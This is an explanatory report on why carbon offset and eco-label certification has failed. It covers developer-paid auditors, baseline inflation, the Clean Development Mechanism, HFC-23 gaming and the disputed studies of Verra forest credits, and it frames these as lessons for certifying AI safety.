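# Failures of carbon offset standards and eco-label certification, and their lessons for certifying AI safety

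## How carbon credits and eco-labels are issued, and who pays whom

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions. An eco-label is a mark used to claim that a product or company has some environmental quality, such as wood from a well-managed forest or low electricity use. For credits and many labels, private organisations write the rules and private firms check compliance. Proposals in the United States would use a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, with private bodies assessing whether AI developers meet safety goals.

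### Why buyers need a certificate

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. *Green Gatekeepers* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2024), a law paper on the certifiers of environmental claims, uses shoes and espresso as examples. Shoes are a search good because a shopper can try them on before paying. A buyer can judge an espresso only by drinking it, which makes it an experience good. The carbon footprint of either product stays hidden even after use. Such a quality is called a credence attribute, and a good that people buy for it is a credence good.

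The quality of a carbon credit is especially hard for a buyer to check. The buyer receives a serial number in a database, and part of what they pay for is a comparison with the emissions that would have occurred without the project. Nobody can observe those emissions, including the seller.

The firm that wants a certificate usually pays for it. Enriques and colleagues explain that once a certificate is public, every buyer can use it for free, so each has a reason to let others pay. They argue that certification can still be reliable when the firm pays. Firms would soon stop buying certificates from a certifier known for issuing false ones, provided that users can spot the false ones and lose money by trusting them. Investors who buy shares relying on careless due diligence do lose money, but someone who buys a carbon credit with no real emissions cut behind it still has the certificate they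 wanted and may never find out. Enriques and colleagues therefore expect reputation to discipline green certifiers less than financial ones.

### From project plan to retired credit

Procedures differ somewhat among carbon standards, but Verra's rules show the usual sequence. Verra, a US non-profit, runs the Verified Carbon Standard and the registry that holds its credits. It issued the current version of the rules in December 2025, though the previous program guide remains active until July 2027, according to its *VCS Program Details* page.

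The process starts with a published method, which sets out how to estimate the baseline and measure the result for one type of project. Verra leads the development of these methods and can revise or withdraw them (Verra, *VCS Program Guide*, 2025). The developer, meaning whoever controls the project, picks a method that fits and writes a project description.

Next the developer needs an auditor. Under Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process* (2025), a project cannot enter the validation stage until the developer has shown proof of a contract with one. The developer chooses the auditor from firms that Verra has approved, and Verra publishes performance results for these firms, partly to help developers choose. The developer also pays the auditor. Most carbon programs use this arrangement, according to the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), written by an expert group that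 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) convened. The ICVCM is a non-profit that sets a voluntary quality threshold for credits. Gold Standard, another standard-setter, is not a party to any agreement between developers, auditors and buyers, under its *Terms and Conditions for Validation and Verification Bodies*.

In validation, the auditor reviews the plan to check whether the method suits the project, whether the baseline follows the rules and whether the project needed money from carbon credits. The public has 30 days to comment. The developer then asks Verra to register the project. Verra's staff check whether the auditor assessed the project properly, but they do not repeat the audit. They can send findings back to the auditor for up to three rounds before returning the request to the developer.

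Once the project is running, the developer measures the results and writes a monitoring report. An auditor under contract to the developer verifies the report, and Verra reviews the file again. Verra expects a request to approve a verification at least every five years. After approval, the registry generates serial numbers, and Verra deposits the credits in the developer's account once the developer has paid a levy. The developer can sell the credits directly or through a broker. A buyer who wants to claim the tonne "retires" the credit, which permanently removes it from circulation so that nobody else can use it.

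### The arithmetic of a credit

The number of credits a project can sell comes from a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage − buffer contribution

The baseline is a forecast or estimate of emissions without the project. ICVCM's *Definitions* (2024) defines it as the outcome "predicted or assumed to occur" without the incentive that credits create. It stands in for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without that incentive, which cannot be measured. Actual emissions are easier to measure. For example, a developer can compare satellite images of a forest from one year to the next.

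Leakage is harm that a project moves elsewhere instead of preventing. Farmers who can no longer clear land inside a protected area may clear land outside it. Leakage can also happen through prices. If a project cuts the supply of timber, loggers elsewhere may fell more trees to meet demand. ICVCM distinguishes these two routes and adds others, such as emissions from producing a fuel that the project uses.

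The buffer contribution deals with permanence, the requirement that stored carbon stay stored, which Verra now calls durability. Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) sets the minimum at 40 years. Because forests can burn, the developer of a forest project contributes a share of its credits to a buffer pool, a common reserve that nobody may trade. The share depends on the project's assessed risks. When a project loses carbon, Verra cancels credits from the pool to cover the loss. The pool works like mutual insurance and is sound only if the contributions match the risks. Biochar Today's *Verra Wins Integrity Council Approval for VCS Version 5 Program Standards* reports that Verra has also begun a pilot in which developers can use insurance or a fund instead of the pool.

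An invented example shows how much the number of credits depends on the baseline. Suppose a forest project has actual emissions of 40,000 tonnes and leakage of 10,000 tonnes, and its buffer contribution is a fifth of what remains after subtracting both from the baseline. The two columns below describe the same forest, with the same trees standing at the end, and differ only in the baseline forecast.

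| Invented example, in tonnes | Original baseline | Doubled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline emissions | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Actual emissions | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Leakage | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Buffer contribution | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Credits to sell | 40,000 | 120,000 |

Doubling the baseline triples the credits because the deductions for actual emissions and leakage stay the same. Each extra tonne in the forecast adds 0.8 of a credit. If emissions without the project would have been 100,000 tonnes, then 80,000 of the 120,000 credits in the right-hand column represent no real reduction. Issuing more credits than the real reduction in emissions justifies is called over-crediting.

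Now suppose that nobody had ever planned to clear more of this forest, and that it would have emitted 40,000 tonnes with or without the project. The project then prevented no emissions, and all the credits in both columns are surplus. They fail the test of additionality, which requires that the benefit would not have occurred without the certificate or the money it brings. Under Verra's version, reductions must exceed business as usual and depend on the incentive from carbon markets. Additionality and the baseline both concern the same counterfactual, and are used to judge whether the project made any difference and how much. An auditor can check that the developer followed the method for answering these questions, but establishing that the answers are true is much harder because nobody can observe the counterfactual.

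### Who earns more when there are more credits

The developer earns more from a higher baseline. At an invented price of US$5 a credit, the forest above would bring in US$200,000 on the original baseline and US$600,000 on the doubled one.

The standard-setter's income usually rises too. Verra (2026) charges developers fixed fees for listing a project (US$1,500), reviewing its registration (US$3,750) and reviewing each verification (US$5,000, half of it an advance on later levies). It also charges an issuance levy of US$0.23 for each tonne of reductions that the developer claims, net of the buffer. For the invented forest, the levy would be US$9,200 on the original baseline and US$27,600 on the doubled one. Account holders pay US$0.02 to transfer a credit and US$0.02 to retire it. Gold Standard charges US$0.25 per credit or, if the developer prefers, a share of the proceeds. ACR (2026), a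 third standard-setter, charges nothing at issuance but collects a fee for each credit at activation.

According to a footnote in its price list, Verra calculates the levy on the tonnes a developer claims, not the tonnes its reviewers approve. If a developer claims 100,000 tonnes and the reviewers approve only 50,000, the total levy for that period stays at US$23,000 and the rate doubles to US$0.46 per credit. Verra therefore loses no levy when its reviewers cut a claim, at least if the developer issues every credit they approved. This design is sensible, but it doesn't remove the larger incentive, because Verra still earns more when developers submit bigger claims and when its methods attract more projects.

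Some newer fees also scale with volume. According to ESG Post's *Verra trials fast-track queue for carbon project reviews*, developers could pay Verra to review their projects sooner in a pilot due to run through September 2026. The price depended on how many credits they expected, and was US$10,000 for fewer than 100,000. Paying does not guarantee approval.

Many programs already forbid auditors from charging fees that depend on a favourable result, as ICVCM's expert group noted, so an auditor who confirms 120,000 credits need not earn more than one who confirms 40,000. Auditors also pay Verra a flat annual fee of US$5,000 to US$9,000, depending on how many of its programs they work in. But auditors want developers to hire them again, and researchers have found client-paid auditors to be lenient in some other industries.

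A larger supply also makes offsets cheaper for the buyer, so nobody in the transaction loses money when the baseline goes up. Verra can later require a developer to make up for excess credits that resulted from the developer's fraud, negligence or honest mistake, generally for six years after issuance. Auditors are less exposed. ICVCM's group found that accountability for such errors varied across programs, and it recommended that auditors bear a proportionate share of responsibility in severe cases where they, rather than the method, were at fault.

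### Kinds of eco-label

Eco-labels involve the same two jobs, setting a standard and verifying that a company meets it. Enriques and colleagues point out that one organisation may do both or leave verification to another. A producer can declare a label itself, in which case nobody outside the company checks the claim. With a third-party label, an outside certifier checks the product or company against a standard before the producer may use the mark.

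Labels also differ in what they reward. Some reward producers for following a process. A forest manager might qualify by keeping a management plan, leaving trees along streams and consulting the neighbours, all of which an auditor can confirm from documents and a site visit. Confirming these practices does not show that the forest holds more wildlife than it otherwise would. Other labels reward a result, such as an appliance using less than a set amount of electricity in a laboratory test. The certifier can check this with a meter and an agreed test, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. A carbon credit also certifies a result, but that result depends on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, so it is much harder to certify than an appliance's electricity use.

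An eco-label is normally a yes-or-no award, whereas carbon credits are issued by quantity. Producers who want an easier time therefore have reason to press for a lower threshold or look for another label that has one. Shoppers would have trouble noticing. Darnell, Ji and Potoski, who studied 189 prominent eco-labels, observe that some have strong rules and others weak ones, and that shoppers rarely have this information when they buy.

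### Checking the checkers

Accreditation is how an outside body decides whether an auditor is fit to audit. National accreditation bodies do most of this work for carbon auditors, following the international standard ISO/IEC 17011. ICVCM's report sets out the steps. The auditor applies for particular sectors, such as energy or forestry. Assessors visit its office to examine its procedures, its staff's competence and its safeguards for impartiality. They also watch it carry out at least one real audit and read the files of one or two projects. The auditor has to correct any faults they find. Someone who took no part in the assessment then decides whether to grant accreditation, which typically lasts four or five years, with surveillance during that time.

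Accreditation tests an auditor's systems and skills, not the outcomes of projects, so an accredited auditor can correctly apply a weak method. Standard-setters also oversee auditors. Verra, for example, can warn or suspend an auditor and report it to the accreditation body. There are few auditors to choose from. In a 2025 count across 14 carbon programs, ICVCM found about 80 approved auditors, only 11 of which were approved under five or more programs.

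Organizations that set carbon credit standards can choose to have their programs assessed by the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM). The council assesses each program as a whole against the council's principles, then separately assesses categories of credit within it, so a program can pass while some of its credits do not.

### The size of the market

The voluntary carbon market, in which companies buy credits without being legally required to, peaked at about US$2 billion in 2022. By April 2026 its value had fallen to roughly a quarter of that, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. Other figures are consistent with this decline. *Quality takes the lead*, a market review by the carbon company Green Earth, gives US$723 million for 2023. Forest Trends' *Benchmark Report Finds the Voluntary Carbon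 Market in Transition* (2025) reports that the volume traded fell 25 percent and the price fell 5.5 percent in 2024, which would bring the 2023 figure down to a little over US$510 million.

Trading in carbon credits has shrunk much faster than their use. Buyers retired 157 million tonnes of credits in 2025, only 7 percent less than the year before, according to Carbon Direct's *Key trends in the 2026 voluntary carbon market* (2026). *State of Carbon Credits 2025*, by Sylvera, which rates carbon credits, implies a market of about US$1 billion for the same year. That figure is the value of credits retired, not traded, so it does not show a recovery from US$500 million. The market is also becoming less strictly voluntary. Sylvera links nearly a quarter of the 2025 retirements to compliance schemes, including the one for international airlines.

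## Wind farms and waste gases in the United Nations offset scheme

Governments ran the first large test of additionality. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the emissions of industrialised countries and created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let those countries meet part of their obligations by paying for emissions cuts in developing countries. The United Nations issued credits to approved projects, and companies that bought the credits could emit more at home. If a project would have gone ahead anyway, each credit let its buyer emit an extra tonne without a matching cut elsewhere, so global emissions rose.

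The CDM was the world's largest offset program and supported more than US$90 billion of renewable energy investment, according to *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025). An authority in the host country, an auditor and the CDM's Executive Board each reviewed every project. The treaty's parties elected the board's ten members. Although an international body ran the scheme, developers chose and paid their auditors, as they do under Verra. The CDM will close at the end of 2026, according to Argus Media's *UN issues first credits under Article 6.4's Pacm* (2026).

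### The additionality tests

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out the standard procedure. A project that was the first of its kind passed at once. For any other project, the developer had to list realistic alternatives, including building the same project without credits. The project failed if it was the only option that complied with generally obeyed laws, because the law already required it.

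The developer then did an investment analysis, a barrier analysis, or both. The usual investment analysis compared the project's expected rate of return, excluding income from credits, with a benchmark such as the government bond rate plus a risk premium. A return below the benchmark suggested that investors would not have built the project for the electricity sales alone.

In a barrier analysis, the developer argued that some other obstacle prevented the project. For example, lenders might consider the country too risky, or nobody there might be trained to maintain the equipment. The developer also had to show that at least one alternative to the project did not face the same obstacle, and that CDM support would help overcome it.

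Finally, a common practice analysis checked the first two. If similar projects already existed in the country, the developer had to identify an essential difference, such as a subsidy that had since ended, or the project failed the test.

### What developers knew and reviewers did not

All of these tests depend on facts that the developer knows best. Suppose a wind farm costs US$100 million, runs for 20 years and earns US$10.4 million a year after running costs. Its return is about 8.3 percent, above the benchmark of 8 percent, so it needs no credits. If the developer forecasts 10 percent less income, the projected return falls to 6.9 percent. Adding US$1 million a year from credits raises it to 8.2 percent, so the project appears to depend on the CDM.

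The rules required developers to show that their conclusion held under reasonable changes to the assumptions. A reviewer who raised the income forecast by a tenth would catch this developer, but a developer could also exaggerate construction and maintenance costs. Calel and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind the calculations.

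A developer whose project looked profitable could still try to qualify through the barrier analysis. Acceptable evidence included written opinions from industry experts, and anecdotes if they were not the only evidence. Reviewers would struggle to disprove a claim that banks had been wary of lending.

In the common practice analysis, the developer could argue for comparing the project with others in one region instead of the whole country. For some project types, the tool also excluded other CDM projects from the comparison. The exclusion makes sense because a subsidised project is poor evidence of what people build without subsidy. But where most developers apply for credits, a widespread technology can fail to count as common practice.

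The reviewers did little to make up for this disadvantage. The head of India's CDM authority, who also chaired the Executive Board, admitted that the authority took the "project developer at his word" on additionality, according to a 2008 US diplomatic cable quoted by Calel and colleagues. Auditors then endorsed almost every project that a host country had approved, and the Board registered more than 95 percent of those. The Board had to make about five decisions per working day between 2004 and 2013, and nearly 15 in the busiest year. Four firms handled over 70 percent of the audits, and none of them scored above a D when an independent organisation graded them from A to F.

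### Wind farms in India

Calel and colleagues tried to measure how many Indian wind farms had received credits they did not need. They looked for pairs in which a farm that received credits was better, in every way that affects profit, than a farm built without them. The company that built the farm without credits presumably expected to make enough money, so the better farm should have been worth building without credits too. Comparing farms this way let the researchers avoid estimating profits, which would have meant relying on the same kind of forecasts as the developers.

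They counted a CDM wind farm as better than one built without credits if it had at least as much capacity, a site at least as windy, and a grid connection that was no longer than the other farm's. Both farms had to be in the same state and date from the same year, so that they faced similar electricity prices and taxes. In Gujarat, for example, a developer with CDM support completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi in 2011. That same year, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits ten miles away at Surajbari, on a less windy site three miles farther from the nearest substation. If Surajbari made financial sense without credits, Jangi should have too.

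Of the 476 Indian wind farms registered with the CDM, 257 had at least one inferior counterpart that went ahead without credits. These 257 accounted for 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. If buyers used all of those credits to emit more, global emissions would rise by about 27 million tonnes. The method misses any farm that would have gone ahead without credits but has no suitable counterpart.

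Calel and colleagues then simulated a lottery that assigned CDM registrations at random. In more than 99 percent of the simulations, farms that clearly did not need support received fewer credits than under the CDM. The researchers attribute the CDM's worse result partly to India's authority, which favoured projects that did most for the country's development goals. Large wind farms in windy places do well on that measure, but they are also the least likely to need support.

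The CDM farms may have had costs that the researchers could not see. To allow for this, the researchers also applied a much stricter test, which counted a farm only if its counterpart had at most half the capacity and half the wind performance, and was at least twice as far from the grid. Farms that met this test still received more than 5 million credits.

The result depends more on the assumption that larger wind farms are more profitable. When the researchers compared only farms of almost equal capacity, the total fell from 27 million credits to 2.5 million. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because few farms have a close match in capacity in the same state and year. The assumption is also reasonable, since planning costs are largely fixed and a larger farm spreads them over more output. But without the CDM, a developer might have built a smaller farm. Allowing for that reduces the total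 to about 8 million credits, which is a safer minimum.

Their global estimate is much weaker. It extends the Indian results to every CDM project, assuming that other kinds of project were as unnecessary as Indian wind farms, and arrives at 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. It also includes credits that developers were expected to receive by 2030. The CDM and a sister scheme had actually issued only 3.3 billion credits, according to *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024).

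Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, judged that 85 percent of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver emission cuts that were both additional and not overestimated. They rated wind and hydropower projects poorly, but judged that projects capturing methane from landfills and coal mines were likely to be additional. These are expert judgements about types of project, and they don't measure how much each project cut emissions.

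VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), which summarizes research by Chen, Ryan and Xu, reports that emissions rose 49 percent over four years at Chinese manufacturers that sold credits. The companies had forecast a 20 percent fall. The researchers attribute 70 percent of the increase to selection, because fast-growing companies were more likely to take part, and the rest to more efficient equipment, which encouraged companies to produce more. Most of the rise would therefore probably have happened without the CDM, but the credits did not bring the promised cuts.

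### Factories that made more waste gas

Some projects can pass the additionality test and still receive far too many credits. HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, traps so much heat that destroying a small amount earns many credits. Factories normally have no commercial reason to destroy it, so Cames and colleagues rated projects that destroy the gas as likely to be additional.

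Credits for destroying the waste gas from refrigerant production were worth far more than the destruction cost, and much more than the refrigerant itself. Factories therefore had a reason to produce more waste gas so that they could be paid to destroy it. This made the baseline unreliable, because it was meant to reflect how much gas the factories would have released without the credits.

Lambert Schneider, a researcher at the Öko-Institut in Berlin, studied how factories responded. Probst and colleagues recount that two HFC-23 projects generated less waste gas during periods when CDM rules prevented them from claiming credits. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss then studied Russian plants in Joint Implementation, the sister scheme for industrialised countries. Waste gas output jumped just when the plants could start earning more credits by generating more of it. Some of these plants made sulphur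 hexafluoride (SF6), another potent greenhouse gas, and their waste gas reached up to 85 times the standard values published by the UN's climate science panel.

The evidence is strong despite the small number of plants, because it compares each factory with itself and the changes coincided with changes in what the factory could earn. The CDM's Executive Board revised its HFC-23 method, but most plants never used the new version because demand for credits had collapsed and they had stopped issuing them. Calel and colleagues point out that regulators could easily ban companies from using such credits once researchers had identified the problem. Wind farms that would have been built without support are harder to exclude, because they produce the same clean electricity as the ones that needed it.

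### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of carbon credits, covering 2,346 projects from both the UN schemes and private standards. They included only experiments and studies with a credible comparison, such as similar forests without a project or the same factory before it could earn credits. For each type of project, they divided the emissions cuts estimated in the studies by the number of credits issued.

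Researchers estimated that less than 16 percent of the 972 million credits they examined represented real emission cuts.

| Project type | Credits that represented real cuts | Evidence behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | A handful of factories |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Three studies of 48 projects |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Two projects in Russia |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Two studies of 52 projects |
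| Wind power in China | 0% | One study of 1,494 CDM projects |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% | Two studies of 106 projects |

Probst and colleagues counted the effect as zero where the studies found no statistically significant effect, but a small benefit could have gone undetected. The evidence is also narrower than the number of projects suggests, because 1,966 of the 2,346 were wind farms in India or China. Calel's Indian wind farms are included in the 2,346 but not in the 16 percent, because the method gives only a minimum for the number of unnecessary projects.

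The synthesis covers 19 percent of all credits issued by the main programs, and these are not a random sample. Calel and colleagues note that researchers have often studied the projects they had most reason to suspect. Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of landfill gas or coal mine methane, two project types that Cames and colleagues rated well. The synthesis therefore does not show that 84 percent of all carbon credits are worthless.

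Several members of the team also wrote studies included in the synthesis, including Schneider on waste gases and Annelise Gill-Wiehl and Barbara Haya on cookstoves. The synthesis is therefore less independent of the earlier research than its size suggests, though this doesn't make its results wrong. The 16 percent figure may also be too high for the projects it covers, because most of the studies ignored some causes of over-crediting, and the synthesis did not account for stored carbon that later escapes or for two projects claiming the same emissions cut.

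The cookstove studies show how these errors arise. Developers give households stoves that burn less wood and earn credits for the wood saved. The number of credits depends on how often people use the new stove, whether they still use the old one, and how much of the wood would have grown back anyway. Developers often rely on simple surveys, in which people may give the answers they think the developer wants. In one experiment in India, researchers randomly chose 96 of 187 households to receive a new stove. About 40 percent of the recipients kept using the old one as well, and the researchers found no significant difference in wood use between the two groups.

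### The first credits under the Paris Agreement

The CDM's successor is named after Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that followed Kyoto. Developers must still prove additionality. Under rules governments adopted in 2021, the project must also go beyond what the law requires, and the assessment must avoid locking in polluting technology. Baselines must be below business as usual, which should leave some margin for error in the forecast.

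Host countries also have more reason to be careful than they did under Kyoto, which set no emissions targets for developing countries. Under the Paris Agreement, every country now has a climate pledge. Cames and colleagues explain that a country with an ambitious pledge makes its own target harder to reach if it sells credits for cuts that were not additional. This incentive is weaker for countries with weak pledges.

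The new scheme's Supervisory Body approved its first credits in February 2026, for a cookstove project in Myanmar that had started under the CDM. Updated data and more cautious calculations resulted in about 40 percent fewer credits than under the CDM, according to UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026). The body's chair, Mkhuthazi Steleki, said this ensured that each credited tonne "genuinely represents a tonne reduced". Companies in South Korea can use some of the credits in the country's emissions trading system, and Myanmar will count the rest towards its own pledge.

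A 40 percent cut in credits may not be enough. If 11 percent of the project's original credits were real, as was average in the cookstove studies, the cut would raise that share only to about 18 percent. The comparison is rough because those studies did not cover the Myanmar project, which may be better or worse than average.

More than 130 organisations want the credits suspended, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026). Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026) claims that the auditor never visited the sites because of the security risks and relied on 22 online interviews, although the project had distributed nearly a million stoves. The letter also says that agencies under military control ran and monitored the project for all but one month of the 17-month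 crediting period, and that the junta very likely profited.

Auditors normally check only a sample, so 22 interviews do not prove that the project received too many credits. But an auditor would have trouble telling over a video call whether a household still cooks on its old stove, a main factor in how much wood it saves. Verra has paused its own projects in Myanmar because of political risks and sanctions, and some buyers have withdrawn from the UN-approved project, according to The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026). The UN is due to review the complaints at a meeting in February 2027.

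## Avoided-deforestation credits certified by Verra

The CDM never issued credits for protecting existing forest. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) explains that governments excluded such projects partly because it was so hard to guarantee that the credits were real. Gold Standard also rejects these projects, but Verra accepts them. In early 2023, credits from such projects made up at least 30 percent of those on sale worldwide, according to *The Carbon Con* (2023), an investigation by the journalists' group SourceMaterial.

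Avoided-deforestation projects, known in the market as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), earn credits for forest that is still standing but would otherwise have been cut down. A developer might hire forest guards, help farmers earn more from land they have already cleared, or stop a logging company from starting work.

### How developers forecast deforestation

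Under Verra's early methods, the developer picked a reference area, a stretch of forest outside the project that faced similar threats. Satellite images showed how quickly the reference area had lost trees, and the developer used a model to forecast from that history how much forest the project would lose without protection. That forecast was the baseline, and it usually stood for ten years, even if deforestation in the region slowed.

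*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares the four methods that most early projects used. The "drivers" in the table are things that make clearing more likely, such as easy access.

| Method | How closely the reference area had to match the project | How the developer could forecast |
|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | Drivers within 10% of the project's range | Regression or past average |
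| VM0007 | Drivers within 20% of the project's range | Straight or curved trend, past average, or population growth |
| VM0009 | No set requirement | Regression |
| VM0015 | Drivers within 10% of the project's range | Straight or curved trend, past average, or simulation |

An invented example shows how much these choices could change the number of credits. A project protects 100,000 hectares of forest and loses 200 hectares a year. One possible reference area lost 0.5 percent of its forest a year over the past decade, which gives a baseline of 500 hectares a year and a saving of 300. Another area, closer to a road, lost 0.8 percent a year, and choosing it doubles the saving to 600 hectares. Suppose the rate near the road rose steadily over the decade, from 0.6 to 1 percent. A developer who uses the past average still claims 600 hectares a year. One who extends the trend forecasts an average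 loss of 1.2 percent over the next decade and claims 1,000 hectares a year, which earns more than three times as many credits as the first reference area would.

Swinfield and colleagues describe a real case in Peru, project 958 in Verra's registry. The reference area was next to the project but much easier to reach, with an average travel time of 13.8 hours compared with 25.5 for the project. It was also only 78 percent forested at the start of the comparison, compared with 95 percent for the project. People tend to clear the forest they can get to, so past deforestation in the reference area was a poor basis for predicting deforestation in the project.

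Developers could also choose between methods, and earlier research cited by Swinfield and colleagues found that developers tended to choose ones that gave higher figures. The rules often allowed more realistic figures. For four projects, the VM0006 method gave results that did not differ significantly from independent estimates.

Some reviewers warned Verra about its methods before it approved them. SourceMaterial reports that Kyle Holland, an auditor who reviewed VM0015, said it would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and proposed a change. Verra's final version let developers use either Holland's change or the original. Auditors who reviewed VM0007 were concerned that a forest could count as threatened just because developers said they intended to cut it down. The owners of Yacumama, an eco-lodge in a remote part of the Peruvian Amazon, later said that without carbon credits they would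 clear-cut their forest. Elias Ayrey, a forest scientist who used to rate projects for a credit seller, pointed out that the owners had no way to get the timber to market. Verra replied that carbon finance had helped the owners run a more sustainable business. Lucio Pedroni, who helped write both methods, accepts that some users abused the system but says only a few projects overestimated their impact.

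### How synthetic control works

Thales West, an ecologist at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, used to audit carbon projects and came to doubt the forecasts. He and his colleagues tested them with synthetic control, a statistical method that estimates what would have happened without a project by using a weighted mix of similar places that had none. In the preprint, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues applied the method to 27 Verra projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in August 2023 as *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*.

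For each project, the team placed 1,000 circles at random across the country, each as large as the project. They kept the circles whose surroundings had been losing forest about as fast as the project's surroundings. A computer then searched for the weighted average of these circles that best matched the project before it started, both in features such as slope and in the amount of forest lost since 2001. The counterfactual is

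loss without the project = (weight 1 × loss in circle 1) + (weight 2 × loss in circle 2) + …

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose a project area lost 3 percent of its forest before the project began, while one circle lost 2 percent and another lost 6 percent. A mix of three quarters of the slower circle and one quarter of the faster one also lost 3 percent. Over the next five years, the slower circle loses 4 percent and the faster one 8 percent, so the mix loses 5 percent. If the project loses 4 percent over the same years, it has saved 1 percent of its forest.

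A developer's baseline is a forecast from old satellite images, whereas the researchers measure the comparison areas after the project has started. If beef prices fall and farmers across the country clear less land, they also clear less in the comparison areas, so the project gets no credit for the change, as it would under the developer's baseline.

The team tested the method in two ways. First, they built each synthetic control using only the first half of the years before the project, then checked how well it predicted the second half. A site passed if the error was less than 0.5 percent of its area. Second, in a placebo test, they estimated the effect of an imaginary project in each of the unprotected circles. The true effect there is zero, so the range of estimates shows how large a difference can arise by chance. They counted a real project's effect as significant only if it fell outside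 that range.

### What West and colleagues found

The researchers treated separate parcels of land as separate sites and dropped those without a good match, which left 26 sites. In the published version, eight showed some evidence of less deforestation than their synthetic controls, up from six in the preprint. The preprint found significant reductions at half the Peruvian sites and at none of those in the three African countries.

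The researchers had enough data on 18 projects to estimate how many credits were real. The projects' developers had expected to earn up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.5 million, or 6 percent, corresponded to emission cuts that the researchers could detect.

The 6 percent figure is probably too low, because the team counted a project's effect as zero unless it was statistically significant. The team's regional averages don't have this problem. In Peru, the projects saved an average of 686 hectares a year, or 19 percent of the deforestation that developers had forecast, compared with 15 percent in Africa and 2 percent in Colombia. When the team chose the control areas differently, the figures were 35 percent in Peru, 10 percent in Africa and 5 percent in Colombia. Even if none of these results were due to chance, the projects saved much less forest than the developers had forecast.

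### Where "more than 90%" came from

On January 18, 2023, the Guardian, the German newspaper Die Zeit and SourceMaterial released the results of a nine-month investigation, seven months before *Science* published the study. The Guardian said in its headline that more than 90 percent of the rainforest offsets from the biggest provider were worthless.

The journalists combined data from West's preprint and his team's 2020 study of 12 projects in Brazil. The two studies covered 36 projects, and the journalists analysed 29 of them, which accounted for about 95 million credits. They used the researchers' estimates of avoided deforestation to calculate how many credits each project should have received. The total was 5.5 million, all from eight projects, so 94 percent of the credits did not represent a cut in emissions.

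The journalists also used a 2022 study by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, who had paired small squares of forest inside each project with similar squares elsewhere. From its data on 32 projects, the journalists calculated that developers had exaggerated the deforestation they avoided by an average of 406 percent, although six projects showed no exaggeration. SourceMaterial also wrote that the projects claimed to cover forests the size of Italy but had protected an area about the size of Venice. That comparison is misleading because the developers never forecast that people would clear all that forest within five years.

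Jones and Hockley (2023) recount in *‘Worthless’ forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change* that Verra called the Guardian's claims "absolutely incorrect", and that its chief executive, David Antonioli, stood down soon afterwards. Antonioli had acknowledged to SourceMaterial that models of avoided deforestation can be unreliable, saying "There's a leap of faith." Swinfield and colleagues report that the controversy over forest credits contributed to the voluntary market losing more than US$1.1 billion in value in 2023.

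### The case against the studies

Verra published a technical review of the studies and the Guardian article, and later *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, which addressed the version in *Science*. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023), a rebuttal by scientists who work with forest data, called for West's team to retract or heavily revise the paper. Several of its arguments are good, although six of its 11 authors worked for Space Intelligence, a company that maps forests from satellite data, and another belonged to a Verra advisory group.

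The critics objected mainly to the control areas. Verra argued that developers look for forests in acute danger, and that the danger depends on local farming practices, access to markets and other conditions the researchers had not measured. A circle elsewhere in the country might have the same slope and be just as far from a town but not face the same threat. It would then lose little forest, and a successful project would seem to have prevented no deforestation. Verra added that its rules require a project to be fully forested at the start, so the land around it has usually lost little forest too. Choosing circles with a similar history of deforestation could therefore mean choosing places that nobody was about to clear.

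Project 934 in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows that this can be a real problem. Mitchard and colleagues explain that the project was meant to stop a logging concession in dense rainforest from becoming active. West's team compared it with four circular areas, three in savanna woodland and one in rainforest more than 600 kilometres away. None contained a logging concession, so they are very weak evidence of what a logging company would have done at the project site. Verra made a similar complaint about projects on Colombia's Pacific coast, which West's team had compared with places in the Amazon and the Andes. It also noted that two projects had only one control area each.

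Both groups of critics objected to the forest map as well. West's team had used Global Forest Change, a worldwide dataset whose creators advise against measuring deforestation by simply counting its pixels. West and colleagues argued that this was reasonable because they used the same map for projects and controls. Mitchard's team showed that the errors do not cancel out. If the map detects a share D of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share F of standing forest as cleared, then

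measured saving = true saving × (D − F)

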